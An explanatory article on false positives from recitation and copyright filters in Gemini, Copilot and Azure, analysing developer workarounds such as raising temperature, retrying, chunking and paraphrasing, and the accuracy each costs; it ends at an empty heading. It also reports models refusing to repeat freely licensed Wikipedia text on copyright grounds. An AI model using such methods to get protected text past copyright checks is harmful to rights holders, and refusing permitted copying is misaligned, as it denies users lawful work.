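# Developer workarounds for false recitation blocks, and what they cost in accuracy

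## What is a recitation block, and when is it a mistake?

A recitation block is a stop that an AI service imposes on a model's answer because the answer appears to match existing text or code. Google applies one to its Gemini models under the name RECITATION. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has one in its coding assistant Copilot, and Microsoft offers another to companies that build products on language models. All three exist mainly to keep other people's copyrighted work out of the output. They also produce false positives, stopping answers that copy nothing or that copy something the user is free to copy, such as a public-domain book or a contract the user uploaded. Developers have complained about these false positives since at least 2024 and have collected workarounds, most of which change the text, the code or the bill.

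### One request, with and without a block

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and providers charge for both input and output tokens. A developer's program sends a prompt through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The service returns the answer either all at once, when the model has finished, or as a stream, piece by piece as the model generates it. Either way, the response includes a finish reason, a field that records why the output ended. Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the reference page for Gemini's responses on Google Cloud, lists seventeen possible values for this field. STOP means that the model came to a natural end, MAX_TOKENS that it reached the length limit, and RECITATION that the content "may be a recitation from a source".

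Google's own sample request shows the difference. The page where Google issues API keys gave developers a short command for testing a new key, which sent the prompt "Explain how AI works" to gemini-1.5-flash-latest. On 11 September 2024 the command failed. *Google example API call fails with "RECITATION"* (johann-petrak, 2024), filed as issue 518 with Google's documentation project, reports that the response held one candidate, Google's term for an answer, with the finish reason RECITATION and no text. The usage count was four tokens for the prompt and four in total. The response did not indicate what the model had written or which source it supposedly resembled.

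Another contributor to the project ran the same command about 20 times on 24 September and got no block. The response pasted into the thread has the same four prompt tokens, 504 tokens of ordinary beginner's explanation, and the finish reason STOP. johann-petrak tried again that day without changing anything, and the command worked. The thread doesn't establish the cause. A model usually words its answer a little differently on each run, and a model name ending in "-latest" lets Google swap in a newer version, so either could explain the recovery.

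With streaming, the block can arrive after the user has started reading. In *finishReason*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, Daniel described a legal assistant running on gemini-3-flash-preview that summarises the contracts, leases, and police and court reports its users upload. In one case, the prompt was 255,707 tokens long. The service had counted 347 tokens of answer when it sent an empty chunk with the finish reason RECITATION, and the user saw the text stop and a generic error appear.

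### What each system compares, and what the developer sees

Google describes the Gemini check in several ways, none of them precise. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says the output "may resemble certain data". Another Google reference page describes the response as "flagged for unauthorized citations", and the error list for the newer Interactions API attributes the stop to "copyright or recitation restrictions". The message that came with Daniel's blocked answer referred to material that resembles existing copyrighted works. Google doesn't publish an error rate or its matching rule, including how long or close a match has to be and what collection of text the output is compared against.

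Some code libraries for an older version of Google's interface partly show how such a check can work. The checker they describe split a text into segments and looked for each one in its sources. Google provided fields for each segment's source dataset and the number of documents that contained it. The whole text received the most severe result given to any segment (BLOCK, CITE or NO_ACTION), so one segment could block a long answer. The libraries contain no threshold, and Google may have replaced the system since, so they are weak evidence about today's Gemini.

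A developer whose Gemini request triggers the check sees the finish reason and sometimes a sentence of explanation. The response can also include citations, each with the position of the matching passage and the source's address, title, licence and publication date. These are optional, and the failed sample call returned none. Some developers have received less information. In *How to translate "finish_reason": 4 from GenerateContentResponse into something meaningful?*, a user of Google's Python library had received only the number 4 and asked what it meant. The newer Interactions API returns the error code `recitation` instead of a finish reason.

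GitHub is much more open about Copilot's public-code filter. It says the filter compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. The index, which GitHub refreshes every few months, excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. Depending on a setting, the feature either blocks a matching suggestion or shows it with a reference to the source repository and any licence information, according to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat. GitHub says that typically less than one percent of suggestions match. That figure counts every match, whether or not the developer had a right to use the code, so it doesn't show how many matches are false positives.

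In blocking mode, Copilot Chat tells the user that the response matched public code. *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilots Obtuse Responsible AI Refusal* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2024) described a thread of complaints about continual messages of this kind, which was still open and drawing comments in late November 2024. A different complaint had been merged into that thread on Microsoft's issue tracker. A developer had asked for the difference between two set-up routines in a testing framework, and Copilot had withheld the answer, citing "Responsible AI policies". That message doesn't mention public code. Developers can easily confuse the two kinds of refusal, and counts of complaints about "Copilot blocks" probably mix them.

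Microsoft's protected material detection checks a model's output for known text and for known source code, using what Microsoft describes as two optional classifiers with yes-or-no results. The text check, which Shao (2024), a Microsoft employee, introduced for general use, looks for matches with an index of song lyrics, news articles, recipes and selected web content, which Microsoft defines as everything on the health site webmd.com. Microsoft counts a match as harmful if it contains more than 11 words of a song's lyrics or more than 200 characters taken verbatim from a news article. It lists lyrics and news in the public domain as acceptable, so a block on a nineteenth-century song would be an error by Microsoft's own definition. Google has published nothing that would let a Gemini user show the same.

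The code check compares output with public GitHub repositories, as kenarcher (2024), also of Microsoft, explained at the launch. It uses Copilot's matching service, which GitHub made available to Microsoft's Azure cloud customers. Microsoft warns that the index behind its version runs only to 6 April 2023, so the check will miss anything added to GitHub later. According to Microsoft's quickstart, a developer who calls the check directly gets back a field named `detected`, true or false, along with the licence and web addresses of the matching code. The application can then withhold the output, send it for revision or let it through.

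Providers run these checks because their customers fear copyright claims. Shao gave that as the reason for Microsoft's text check. GitHub has tied its indemnity, a promise to cover customers against such claims, to the blocking filter, and later extended it to business customers who let matching code through and comply with the licences cited. Microsoft warns that coverage under its Customer Copyright Commitment may require the code check. Providers have good reason to tolerate a fair number of false positives, because a missed match can end in a lawsuit for the provider or its customer, while a false positive delays a developer by an afternoon.

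### Blocks and refusals

To a user, a recitation block can look just like a model declining to help, but the block comes from a filter rather than the model. Google's guide to blocked responses, last updated in August 2025, describes a model that generates a response and content filters that then block it. The developer receives the answer with its `content` field unset and its finish reason filled in. (If the filters block the prompt before the model receives it, there is no candidate, and the reason appears in a separate field.) In its older libraries, Google likewise used the result of a dedicated recitation checker as one of the inputs that determined whether the end user would see the text. Google's short definition of RECITATION is less clear because it begins "The model stopped generating", which can suggest that the model decided to stop.

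A refusal is ordinary output in which the model declines the request, so the finish reason is normally STOP, as for any finished answer. In bulk document processing, a program that looks only at the finish reason will catch a block but save a refusal as if it were the document's text. The remedies also differ. Telling a model that the user owns a document may stop it from refusing, but there is no obvious reason this would affect a check that compares output with stored text. *Encountering the finishReason*, an undated thread that names no model version, describes developers who had full rights to the documents they were extracting and said so in the prompt. They still got blocks, some with a link to a copy of the same text on the open web.

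Models also cite copyright when refusing to reproduce text that anyone may reproduce. The best evidence comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 3,121 English Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, put "repeat after me:" in front of each, and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese model DeepSeek. They also sent DeepSeek a Chinese translation of each page. They repeated this every two weeks through the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

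GPT models occasionally explained that they could not repeat the passage "verbatim due to its length and copyright policies". Wikipedia's licences permit copying with attribution, and Dai and colleagues call these refusals overly cautious, but they did not count them separately. Length was a far more common reason, accounting for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals even after the researchers had shortened the text and tried again. The percentages above are therefore little evidence of how often copyright caused a refusal, and they also include some error codes that the services returned instead of written answers. The topics were chosen for their social and political sensitivity, so the rates are a poor guide to other kinds of text.

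The models' stated reasons for refusing may also be unreliable. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat one article as too long, yet the researchers found over 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer one. For 173 pages, it complied on some collection dates and refused on others. A model can cite copyright without having compared the text with a protected work.

### False positives on record

The clearest false positives are on answers with nothing to copy. In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, an undated thread on Google's cloud forum where posters mention Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models, one developer was blocked on "Count from 1 to 100, print numbers as words" and on a list of 30 cities. Another was blocked on a routine PHP function that creates a table of users, and a third on the question "What is information security?" Any correct count from one to a hundred will match many web pages because there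 is only one way to do it. In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a developer transcribing noisy audio traced the blocks to long runs of a repeated syllable, such as "na na na", which they assumed appeared many times in the training data.

In other cases the match may well be real, and the developer objects to the block itself. In the thread *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee had put some 24,000 PDFs through gemini-1.5-flash-002 by the time blocks began in large numbers, 3,000 of them on the previous day. The documents were free to download from the website of the FDA, the US medicines regulator, and the prompt had not changed in a long time. The citation returned was to a patent application that Martin_Phee was not using. Regulatory papers and patents on the same product may share wording, so the checker could have found a true overlap, but the block would still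 have stopped someone from extracting the contents of a public document. The thread is undated, but the model version places it in late 2024 at the earliest.

"Arthur the Rat" is a standard test passage in speech research, and the Dictionary of American Regional English offers a recording of it with an accurate transcript. A poster in *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio*, which gives no date or model version, had used the recording to count Gemini's transcription errors until the service stopped accepting it. The published transcript made the recording useful as a test, but it is also the text a recitation check is most likely to match, and the more accurately the model transcribes, the closer its output comes to that text.

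Whether such a block is a mistake depends on the standard. The Gemini check may have been right that "Arthur the Rat" and the rights holders' documents on the open web matched existing text. It was wrong if the standard is whether the user may lawfully have the output, which comparing texts cannot determine without a record of who holds the rights and who has permission. Copilot's filter has the same limitation in blocking mode. Its index covers all public repositories, so a developer's own published code can trigger a block, and code under a permissive licence still counts as a match.

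No one knows how often these blocks happen. People post on forums when a request fails but seldom when it succeeds, and the few failure rates they give are impressions. One poster in the cloud forum thread estimated that gemini-1.5-flash failed about 95% of the time when sorting information from job descriptions, but gave no count. The blocks have also occurred with a newer model. *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* includes a log dated 18 June 2026 in which Gemini 3.5 Flash returned an empty answer with the same finish reason as Google's sample call in 2024.

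## Why does passing a text-matching filter usually mean changing the text?

A filter that blocks output for matching stored text lets the output through once it stops matching. Another wording works just as well when a developer wants a fresh explanation of how AI works. But when the developer is transcribing an old book, the filter blocks the correct transcript. While the filter is on, a model's transcript of an indexed book can pass only if it contains errors, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum number.

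### Three measures of fidelity

What counts as an error depends on the job. Transcription accuracy is usually measured by the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn the output into the source, divided by the length of the source. A 3,000-character page with 20 wrong letters has an error rate of about 0.7%, which may be good enough for a searchable archive. The measure weights all characters equally, so a missing comma counts as much as a wrong digit in a drug dose.

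A quotation has to match its source exactly, so one changed word in forty makes it a misquotation, however low the character error rate is.

What a program does matters much more than its exact characters, so developers run tests to check that the behaviour is the same. Renaming a variable throughout a file can change hundreds of characters without changing the behaviour, while replacing `<` with `<=` adds one character and can make a loop run one time too many. Tests only cover the cases someone thought to write, so two versions that pass the same tests may still behave differently in other cases.

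The same small change can score very differently on these measures. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested MemFree decoding, which stops a model from picking any token that would complete a forbidden run of text. One output said that a storm "is forecast to approach Bermuda", with an extra space, where the researchers expected "forecasted". Those three edits would barely affect an error rate, but they would make a quotation inaccurate. Because "is forecast" is correct English, a proofreader without the source would probably miss the changed word.

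### The smallest possible damage

According to GitHub's *Preview*, a blog post about features planned for 2023, Copilot's public-code filter blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. Salva, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, adds that the software strips spaces and tabs before comparing the text. When it finds a match, it discards the suggestion and moves on to the next one in the queue.

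Suppose a filter blocks any output that shares a run of k characters with its index, and the index contains the whole of a text N characters long. The text can be divided into floor(N/k) full blocks of k consecutive characters (N/k rounded down). The filter will block a copy that reproduces even one of these blocks exactly, so each block needs at least one edit. Because the blocks don't overlap, one edit can't change two of them. A copy that passes the filter must therefore contain at least floor(N/k) edits, and for a long text its character error rate is at least about 1/k.

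With GitHub's k of 150, a text of 3,000 characters divides into 20 blocks. The output needs at least one change in each block, so it needs at least 20 changes, an error rate of about 0.7%.

Computer scientists use the same reasoning to find misspelt phrases in long texts. Baeza-Yates and Navarro prove a general version in *New and Faster Filters for Multiple Approximate String Matching*. In the simplest case, if a phrase occurs with at most e errors and a program cuts it into e + 1 pieces, at least one piece must occur unaltered. The program can first search for exact copies of the pieces, which is fast, and make the slower comparison only where it finds one.

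Real output will usually need more than the minimum of twenty edits, because twenty are enough only if they are spread almost evenly through the text. Language models don't space their edits that way. They write in tokens, so even their smallest change tends to replace a word or part of a word, and a model told to vary its wording will change far more than one letter in every 150.

Such a rule is stricter for quotations than the percentage suggests. No exact quotation of 150 characters or more, about 25 words of English, could pass if its source were in the index.

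Changes do less harm in code. All 20 could be to variable names, and the program would still pass its tests. The filter ignores whitespace, so re-indenting the file would achieve nothing, and N should count only the other characters. But changes can still make code less conventional. GitHub gives the example of a line that appears verbatim in thousands of files because it is the usual way to start a JavaScript application in the React framework. Without spaces, the line has only 62 characters, well under the limit. Several standard lines in a row could exceed it, and the developer would then get less familiar code.

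Microsoft's published definitions for protected material detection give other minimums. The 200-character limit for news means at least 14 changes in 3,000 characters, or 0.5%. The 40-character threshold for personal anecdotes in recipes means at least 75 changes, or 2.5%. The 11-word limit for lyrics means changing at least 25 words of a 300-word song. These figures assume that Microsoft's classifiers apply the definitions exactly, which Microsoft doesn't promise.

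### Where the minimum is too low, and where it doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that the filter looks for exact runs. A filter that also catches near-matches forces more changes. Microsoft's definition of harmful news content includes more than 200 characters "substantially similar" to a block of an article, and changing a few letters would hardly make a passage dissimilar. Google used a near-match rule for a different purpose in *Gemma* (2024), its report on a family of openly available models. To test whether the models had memorised their training data, Google gave them 50 tokens of a document and compared the next 50 tokens they wrote with the original. It found roughly 50% more memorised text when it counted continuations within an edit distance of 10% as well as exact matches.

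Suppose a filter rejected any 150-character block reproduced with 15 or fewer edits, a tolerance of 10%. By the general lemma, each block would then need at least 16 edits, so the 3,000-character text would need at least 320, an error rate of nearly 11%. No provider has published this rule, and Google hasn't said that Gemini's filter resembles the Gemma test. GitHub's check has to search billions of files within 10 to 20 milliseconds, which is a practical reason to prefer exact matching.

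The worked example assumes that one matching stretch of 150 characters is enough for a block. GitHub's wording could also mean that the whole suggestion has to match, and the minimum would then be much lower. The current check also includes surrounding code, so a short suggestion might match partly because of what the developer had already typed.

Nobody outside Google can calculate the minimum error rate for Gemini, because Google Cloud doesn't give the window's length. It says only that its Gemini models are meant not to replicate existing content "at length". The minimum would be 2% for a 50-character window and 0.2% for a 500-character one.

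A short window also produces more false positives. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that only a long match is good evidence that a model has memorised something, and gives the accepted standard as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A shorter match may be coincidence, as in Cooper's invented example, "two cups on the table", which a model might write without having seen the book in question. GitHub's 150 characters would fall short of that standard in ordinary English prose, but the standard wasn't designed for code, which repeats itself in different ways.

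Cooper also points out that a chatbot which repeats a sentence from its prompt is merely following instructions, so the repetition is not evidence of what it was trained on. A filter that compares only the output with an index will find the same match whether the text came from the prompt or from training. This is probably what happened to the rights holders in *Encountering the finishReason*, whose documents were also on the open web. They told the model that the task was optical character recognition (reading text from images) rather than writing, and forced the output into a fixed data format. The blocks continued, as one would expect if the match was real, because neither measure changes the words.

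The minimum covers only text that the filter can match. Code that GitHub hasn't yet indexed doesn't count towards N. A French passage doesn't count under Microsoft's check either, because *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes the protected material models as English-only.

The calculation gives no minimum when a filter blocks text that has no source. In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a developer whose noisy recordings came out as "na na na" often got these blocks at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely token. If the syllables were the model's misreading of noise, a different output could pass the filter and be more accurate. A second version of a routine explanation or a list of cities may also be just as useful as the first.

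### Four kinds of workaround

Developers work around the filter in four ways. They change how much the model generates at once, change the text, change or replace the filter, or stop asking the model to retype the text. Daniel, whose legal assistant lost answers partway through, asked on Google's forum about examples of the first three: splitting documents up, telling the model to paraphrase, and switching the check off.

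In its troubleshooting guide, Google recommends altering the text by making the prompt as unique as possible and raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. In *Gemeni 2.5 models*, a thread about two preview models from May 2025, a developer who had raised the temperature to 1.5 reported some success but called the method unreliable. Someone replying in the undated thread *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API* suggested raising the temperature or trying again. Retrying also changes the text, because if the filter hasn't changed, an answer that passes must differ from the one that failed. When the match is real, every workaround that changes the text must make a transcript or quotation less accurate.

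Rewriting copied text can change the wording without losing the facts. Zhang and colleagues built a system, BloomScrub, that finds long runs copied from a collection of news articles, has a second model rewrite them, and checks again until none is left or it reaches a limit on attempts. They tried it on a small Llama model they had trained on the articles. About a fifth of the model's ordinary outputs contained a copied run of more than 100 characters, and rewriting removed almost all of them. On New York Times articles, the score for answering factual questions went from 47.9% to 47.8%. That result is encouraging for summaries, but the test counted moving away from the source's wording as success, so it doesn't help anyone who needs that wording.

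Some phrases, such as names, can't be reworded. Zhang and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 50 characters, and found that one church's full name was 62 characters long. Their rewriting model could leave such names unchanged. When they allowed no exceptions, the system replaced any answer still over the limit with a refusal, and the average relevance score on the New York Times articles fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5.

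Chunking changes how much text the model generates at once, and streaming changes how much the service delivers at once, but neither has to change the wording. Chunking barely lowers the minimum number of changes needed unless the pieces are tiny. Under a 150-character rule, three answers of 1,000 characters need six changes each, or 18 in all, compared with 20 for a single 3,000-character answer. Only answers shorter than 150 characters, about two lines of print, would need none. The developer who logged empty answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026 was already chunking, but the chunks were still very large. One blocked request described in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* was a chunk of 500 records with a prompt of 58,851 tokens.

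The wording can stay intact if the developer can alter or replace the filter. For example, Copilot has an option to show matching code with its source, which GitHub applies to matches of 150 characters or more. Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant, has a similar editor setting that controls whether suggestions matching cited sources appear. The Gemini API's check cannot be bypassed, according to the reply that suggested retrying. A developer can move to another provider, but the new model may make transcription errors of its own.

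The remaining approach is to have ordinary software copy the text. The model might return only the page and paragraph where a clause begins and ends, and a short program would then copy the clause from the original file. The model's output then contains no long passage for the filter to match, and the copied words are exactly those in the file, although the model can still identify the wrong clause. This works only if the developer already has the text in machine-readable form. A scan or recording must first be transcribed, and if Gemini does the transcription, its transcript still has to pass the filter.

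## Do a higher temperature or repeated attempts get the text through intact?

Google advises developers who get a RECITATION stop to make the prompt as unique as possible and raise the temperature. Some developers send the same request again. All three methods depend on how much the task allows the wording to vary, and a short formula gives a rough estimate of the damage from raising the temperature.

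### What temperature does to a copied page

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The service turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The standard formula is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of drawing token i, z_i is that token's score, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. They depend only on the gaps between scores. A low temperature widens these gaps, so the highest-scoring token gets almost all the probability, while a high temperature narrows them and gives the other tokens more of a chance. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the service takes the top-scoring token instead, according to older Google documentation.

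Suppose a model transcribes a page of 1,000 tokens, and at each step it samples either the correct token or a wrong one whose score is 7 lower. At temperature T, the chance of drawing the wrong token is 1 / (1 + exp(7/T)), and multiplying by 1,000 gives the expected number of errors on the page.

| Temperature | Chance of a wrong token at each step | Expected wrong tokens per page | Chance of a perfect page |
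|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.0008 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,098 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 107 | 9 | less than 0.01% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the errors by ten, but the page might still be blocked. By Google's rule of thumb of four characters to a token, the page has about 4,000 characters, so nine wrong tokens split it into ten correct stretches averaging almost 400 characters. A filter that blocked any match of 150 characters, as GitHub's rule for code does, would still reject it. Getting past that filter would take about 25 errors, almost evenly spaced. If the Gemini check only blocks much longer matches, the page might pass, but with nine errors in it.

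### Which words change

The constant gap of 7 is the least realistic part of this example. The gap may be much larger for a clearly printed, common word and much smaller for a smudged digit. With a gap of 2, the chance of a wrong token is about 2% at T = 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and 21% at T = 1.5. On a page with ten such digits, the model would get about one wrong on average at T = 1.

A second setting, top-P, concentrates the errors further. The service adds tokens in order, from most to least likely, until their combined probability reaches a set share, and then draws only from those. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the reference page for a model released in July 2026, gives a default share of 0.95. In the example with a gap of 7, the correct token has more than 95% of the probability at all three temperatures, so this setting would remove the wrong token and leave no errors. But the correct reading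 of the smudged digit has only 88% at T = 1, so the wrong reading stays in the draw.

Random errors should therefore fall mostly where the model gives several readings similar probabilities. In an old book, these are probably names, numbers and old spellings, among other things. The rest of a sentence nearly always identifies a blurred "the", but it seldom shows whether a date is 1763 or 1768. The model may also replace an old spelling such as "shew" with "show", which is far more common in its training data. This is an inference from the formula, because the developers who reported trying higher temperatures didn't list the words that changed. If it's right, the character error rate will understate the damage.

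A low temperature doesn't guarantee a correct copy either, because the model's first choice can be wrong. If the source has "shew" but the model gives "show" a higher score, it will modernise the spelling every time at T = 0. At a higher temperature, it would sometimes depart from its first choice and copy "shew" correctly.

### Where raising it has helped

The clearest success came from the developer whose noisy recordings were transcribed as "na na na". In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, this developer reported that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 for transcriptions solved the problem. The post includes no count of blocks before and after the change, and no check of the transcripts.

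The higher temperature may have worked here by breaking a loop. After a model has written the same syllable several times, the most likely next token can be that syllable again, and at temperature 0 there is no random sampling to break the repetition. Google has since warned in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* that temperatures below the default of 1.0 may cause looping, and it strongly recommends keeping the default. Its troubleshooting guide also recommends 0.8 or higher for several kinds of repeated output. If someone in the recording actually sings "na na na", though, a transcript without the repetition would be wrong.

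Raising the temperature above 1 has a weaker record. The developer in *Gemeni 2.5 models* who tried 1.5 found that it only partly helped with answers based on web search results. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that most of the extra variety has already appeared by T = 1. Where a model is free to choose its words, the leading candidates often have similar scores. If the top two scores differ by 1, the second choice has no chance of being picked at T = 0, a 27% chance at T = 1 and a 34% chance at T = 1.5. The two reports cover different tasks and models, though, and neither developer ran a controlled comparison.

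Google's troubleshooting guide recommends a higher temperature but gives the permitted range as 0.0 to 1.0. A developer who had kept a Gemini 3 model at its default of 1.0, as Google strongly recommended, was already at the top of that range.

The other half of the advice, to use a more unusual prompt, has the same limitation as raising the temperature. Asking the model to explain how AI works to a beekeeper will change the sentences it writes, but an accurate transcription of a page has the same sentences whatever the prompt. One poster in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, who was parsing public PDFs from the FDA's website, tried changing the prompt without success. This may be Martin_Phee again, since the documents and the sudden start of the blocks are the same, so it shouldn't count as a separate case.

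### The public-domain books

The fullest account of retries is in the thread *New RECITATION false positives in public domain works*, whose poster was using gemini-3-flash-preview for optical character recognition on public-domain books "hundreds of years old". The poster submitted the pages through batch processing, in which the service works through a large set of requests together instead of answering each one immediately. The thread is undated, but Google released that model on 17 December 2025, so the post is probably from 2026.

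False RECITATION stops had risen from about one page in 2,000 to one in 50, which the poster said made the results unusable. Processing also cost 2.5 times as much as it had for earlier books. Rewriting the prompt to give the book's title and explain that it was in the public domain made no apparent difference. The poster ruled out a higher temperature because "the entire point is fidelity". When the poster sent the failed pages again, 90% of them failed again, and the poster wrote, "I cannot run this ten times to finally get good results."

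One person reported these figures, without saying how many pages they were based on. The poster also doesn't name the earlier model, and the books and the prompt had changed too, so the fortyfold rise can't be attributed to the model alone. A newer model could cause more blocks simply by reading old type more accurately, because its transcript would match the original text more closely.

The figures are still good enough to test the idea of running the pages ten times. In a batch of 2,000 pages, one block in 50 means 40 missing pages, compared with one at the old rate. If each missing page has a 90% chance of failing on every new attempt, regardless of earlier results, the first rerun leaves 36 pages, the second about 32, and the tenth 40 × 0.9^10, or about 14. By then the developer has sent about 260 extra requests to recover 26 pages. Getting down to one missing page would take about 35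 reruns.

Even that is probably optimistic, because the attempts are unlikely to be independent. If blocks struck pages at random, a rerun would fail at the same rate as the first run, one page in 50. Instead it failed nine times in ten. Something about those particular pages sets off the filter, and the pages probably differ among themselves too. A rerun that fails 90% of the time fits several situations:

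| Pages behind the 40 blocks | Still missing after one rerun | Still missing after ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 fail 90% of the time | 36 | 14 |
| 20 fail 80% of the time, 20 always fail | 36 | 22 |
| 4 get through, 36 always fail | 36 | 36 |

The easier pages get through first and the harder ones remain, so 14 is the lowest of the three figures. If each page's chance of failing stays the same from one attempt to the next, no other mixture with an average of 90% can give a lower figure. If the poster had tried a second rerun and recovered three or four of the 36 remaining pages, carrying on might have been worthwhile. If it had recovered none, the rest probably needed another method.

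The temperature also affects how much one attempt differs from the next. The poster doesn't say which temperature they used. If it was 0, which people often choose when they want exact copies, the model would have written nearly the same transcript each time, and the filter would have had nearly the same text to match. At 1.0 the model samples each word at random, but on a clearly printed page it still almost always picks the correct one.

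The poster doesn't say how accurate the recovered pages were. There is reason to check them more carefully than the others, because if the filter didn't change, each must differ from its blocked version. The difference might be harmless, such as a missing running header, or it might be a misread word. Retrying until a page passes therefore tends to select transcripts with mistakes. In the two-token example at T = 1, a filter that blocked only perfect copies would stop 40% of attempts, and the transcripts that got through would average 1.5 wrong tokens instead of 0.9.

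### Sending the same prompt again

Another poster in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* recommended resending exactly the same prompt, since the model may produce a response that doesn't trigger the block. The poster suggested treating the block as an error that a program can retry immediately, without the usual exponential backoff (waiting longer before each new attempt).

Google advises developers to change the prompt or context after a recitation stop, and to resend a request unchanged only after temporary faults such as timeouts, rate limits and server errors. Its code libraries retry those faults automatically, up to four times in the Python version, starting with a wait of about a second. Recitation stops aren't on the libraries' list of errors to retry, so a developer who wants to resend blocked requests will probably have to write that step.

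The forum tip about waiting is sensible, because backoff gives an overloaded server time to recover but doesn't remove a text match. Whether to resend the same prompt depends on the task. Google's sample request to explain how AI works later succeeded unchanged. An explanation can be worded in many ways, so another attempt has a fair chance of avoiding the match. The book pages each had one correct wording, and only about a tenth of them got through on the second attempt.

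Resending an identical prompt is least useful at temperature 0, where the model should choose the same tokens again, although small differences in the computation can occasionally change the answer. Some developers also fix the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, to make results repeatable. The sample request in Google's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0 and the seed to 5. A developer who copies those settings and retries a blocked request will probably get the same blocked answer.

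Changing the prompt can help more with an explanation or a summary, because a new instruction alters the model's token scores at every step. It helps with a transcript only if it changes the transcribed text. A developer copying text could reasonably retry once or twice, in case a loop or other mistake in the first output caused the match, and then set the page aside. Each retry may add to the bill, and a program without a retry limit could keep resending a page that never passes.

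### The end of the temperature setting in 2026

Google once suggested that developers start at a temperature of 0.2 for most purposes and raise it if the model gave a fallback response. With Gemini 3 it began recommending 1.0 for everything, and during 2026 it locked the temperature setting for some models in AI Studio, the website where developers try them out. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, Manuel_Cojulun asked whether the lock was a bug and learned that it was intended. The setting still worked through the API, and Manuel_Cojulun asked whether it always would.

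Users raised the same complaint about Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out on 19 May. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one user argued that the model was unsuitable for long chats because they need a lower temperature and top-P. Another replied that both settings could still be changed through the API.

That changed on 21 July, when Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google announced that the API would ignore temperature, top-P and the related setting top-K from these models on, and that future generations would answer any request that included them with an HTTP 400 (invalid request) error. Google Cloud applied the same rule to 3.6 Flash, where the temperature stays at 1.0 whatever value the developer sends. In August, Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirmed that the next model ignored the settings too. Yet in late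 August, the troubleshooting guide still recommended a higher temperature for recitation stops.

Many programs respond to a block by raising the temperature and trying again. Gemini 3.6 Flash silently ignores the temperature setting, so both attempts run at the same temperature. If the second one succeeds, the cause was a new random draw or a change on Google's side. Developers who report that a higher temperature cured a block on a model that ignores the setting are crediting the temperature for what the retry did.

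Google is also withdrawing the older models that still responded to the setting. On 8 October, it began sending Gemini API requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. From 1 December, it redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash and for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a service that collects software announcements. Google's notice about the switch lists the removal of the sampling settings as a change that could break existing programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available, but since September Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who were already using them.

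Developers who never wanted a higher temperature also lose control over it. A program that transcribed documents with Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0 now calls a model that ignores that setting and manages its own sampling. If that model samples at 1.0 with a top-P of 0.95, as Google lists for 3.6 Flash, it would choose the other reading of the smudged digit from the earlier example 12% of the time, whereas at temperature 0 the program always got the model's first choice. The new model may read smudged digits better, which would widen the gap between the two readings' probabilities and could more than make up for the random sampling. To know whether it does, the developer would need to compare both models' transcripts with the original documents.

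Google suggests making output more consistent by writing explicit rules into the system instruction, which applies to the whole conversation. For 3.7 Flash, it also suggests using the thinking level, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, and a fixed answer format. An instruction to copy exactly may well raise the correct word's score, but none of these options makes the model always choose the highest-scoring word. A fixed format controls which fields appear in the answer, but not the words inside them.

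The withdrawal extends to the newest models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give 10 November for Gemini 4 Carbon, 12 November for Hydrogen and 18 November for Neon. In its migration guide, Google tells developers moving to any of the four to remove the temperature setting. The guide lists an HTTP 400 error for two outdated ways of controlling the model's thinking, but not for temperature. Given the July announcement, Gemini 4 will probably reject the setting, and a single test request would show whether it does. A program that gets a 400 error should drop the setting rather than retry, since the same request would fail every time.

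On 26 August Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a dedicated speech-to-text model that audio developers can use instead of a general-purpose model. It accepts a custom vocabulary of up to 1,000 terms, which might help with names. Google didn't mention recitation in its announcement, so a developer with a recording like "Arthur the Rat" would have to test whether the model returns a transcript.

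## What is lost when the model is asked to paraphrase instead of quote?

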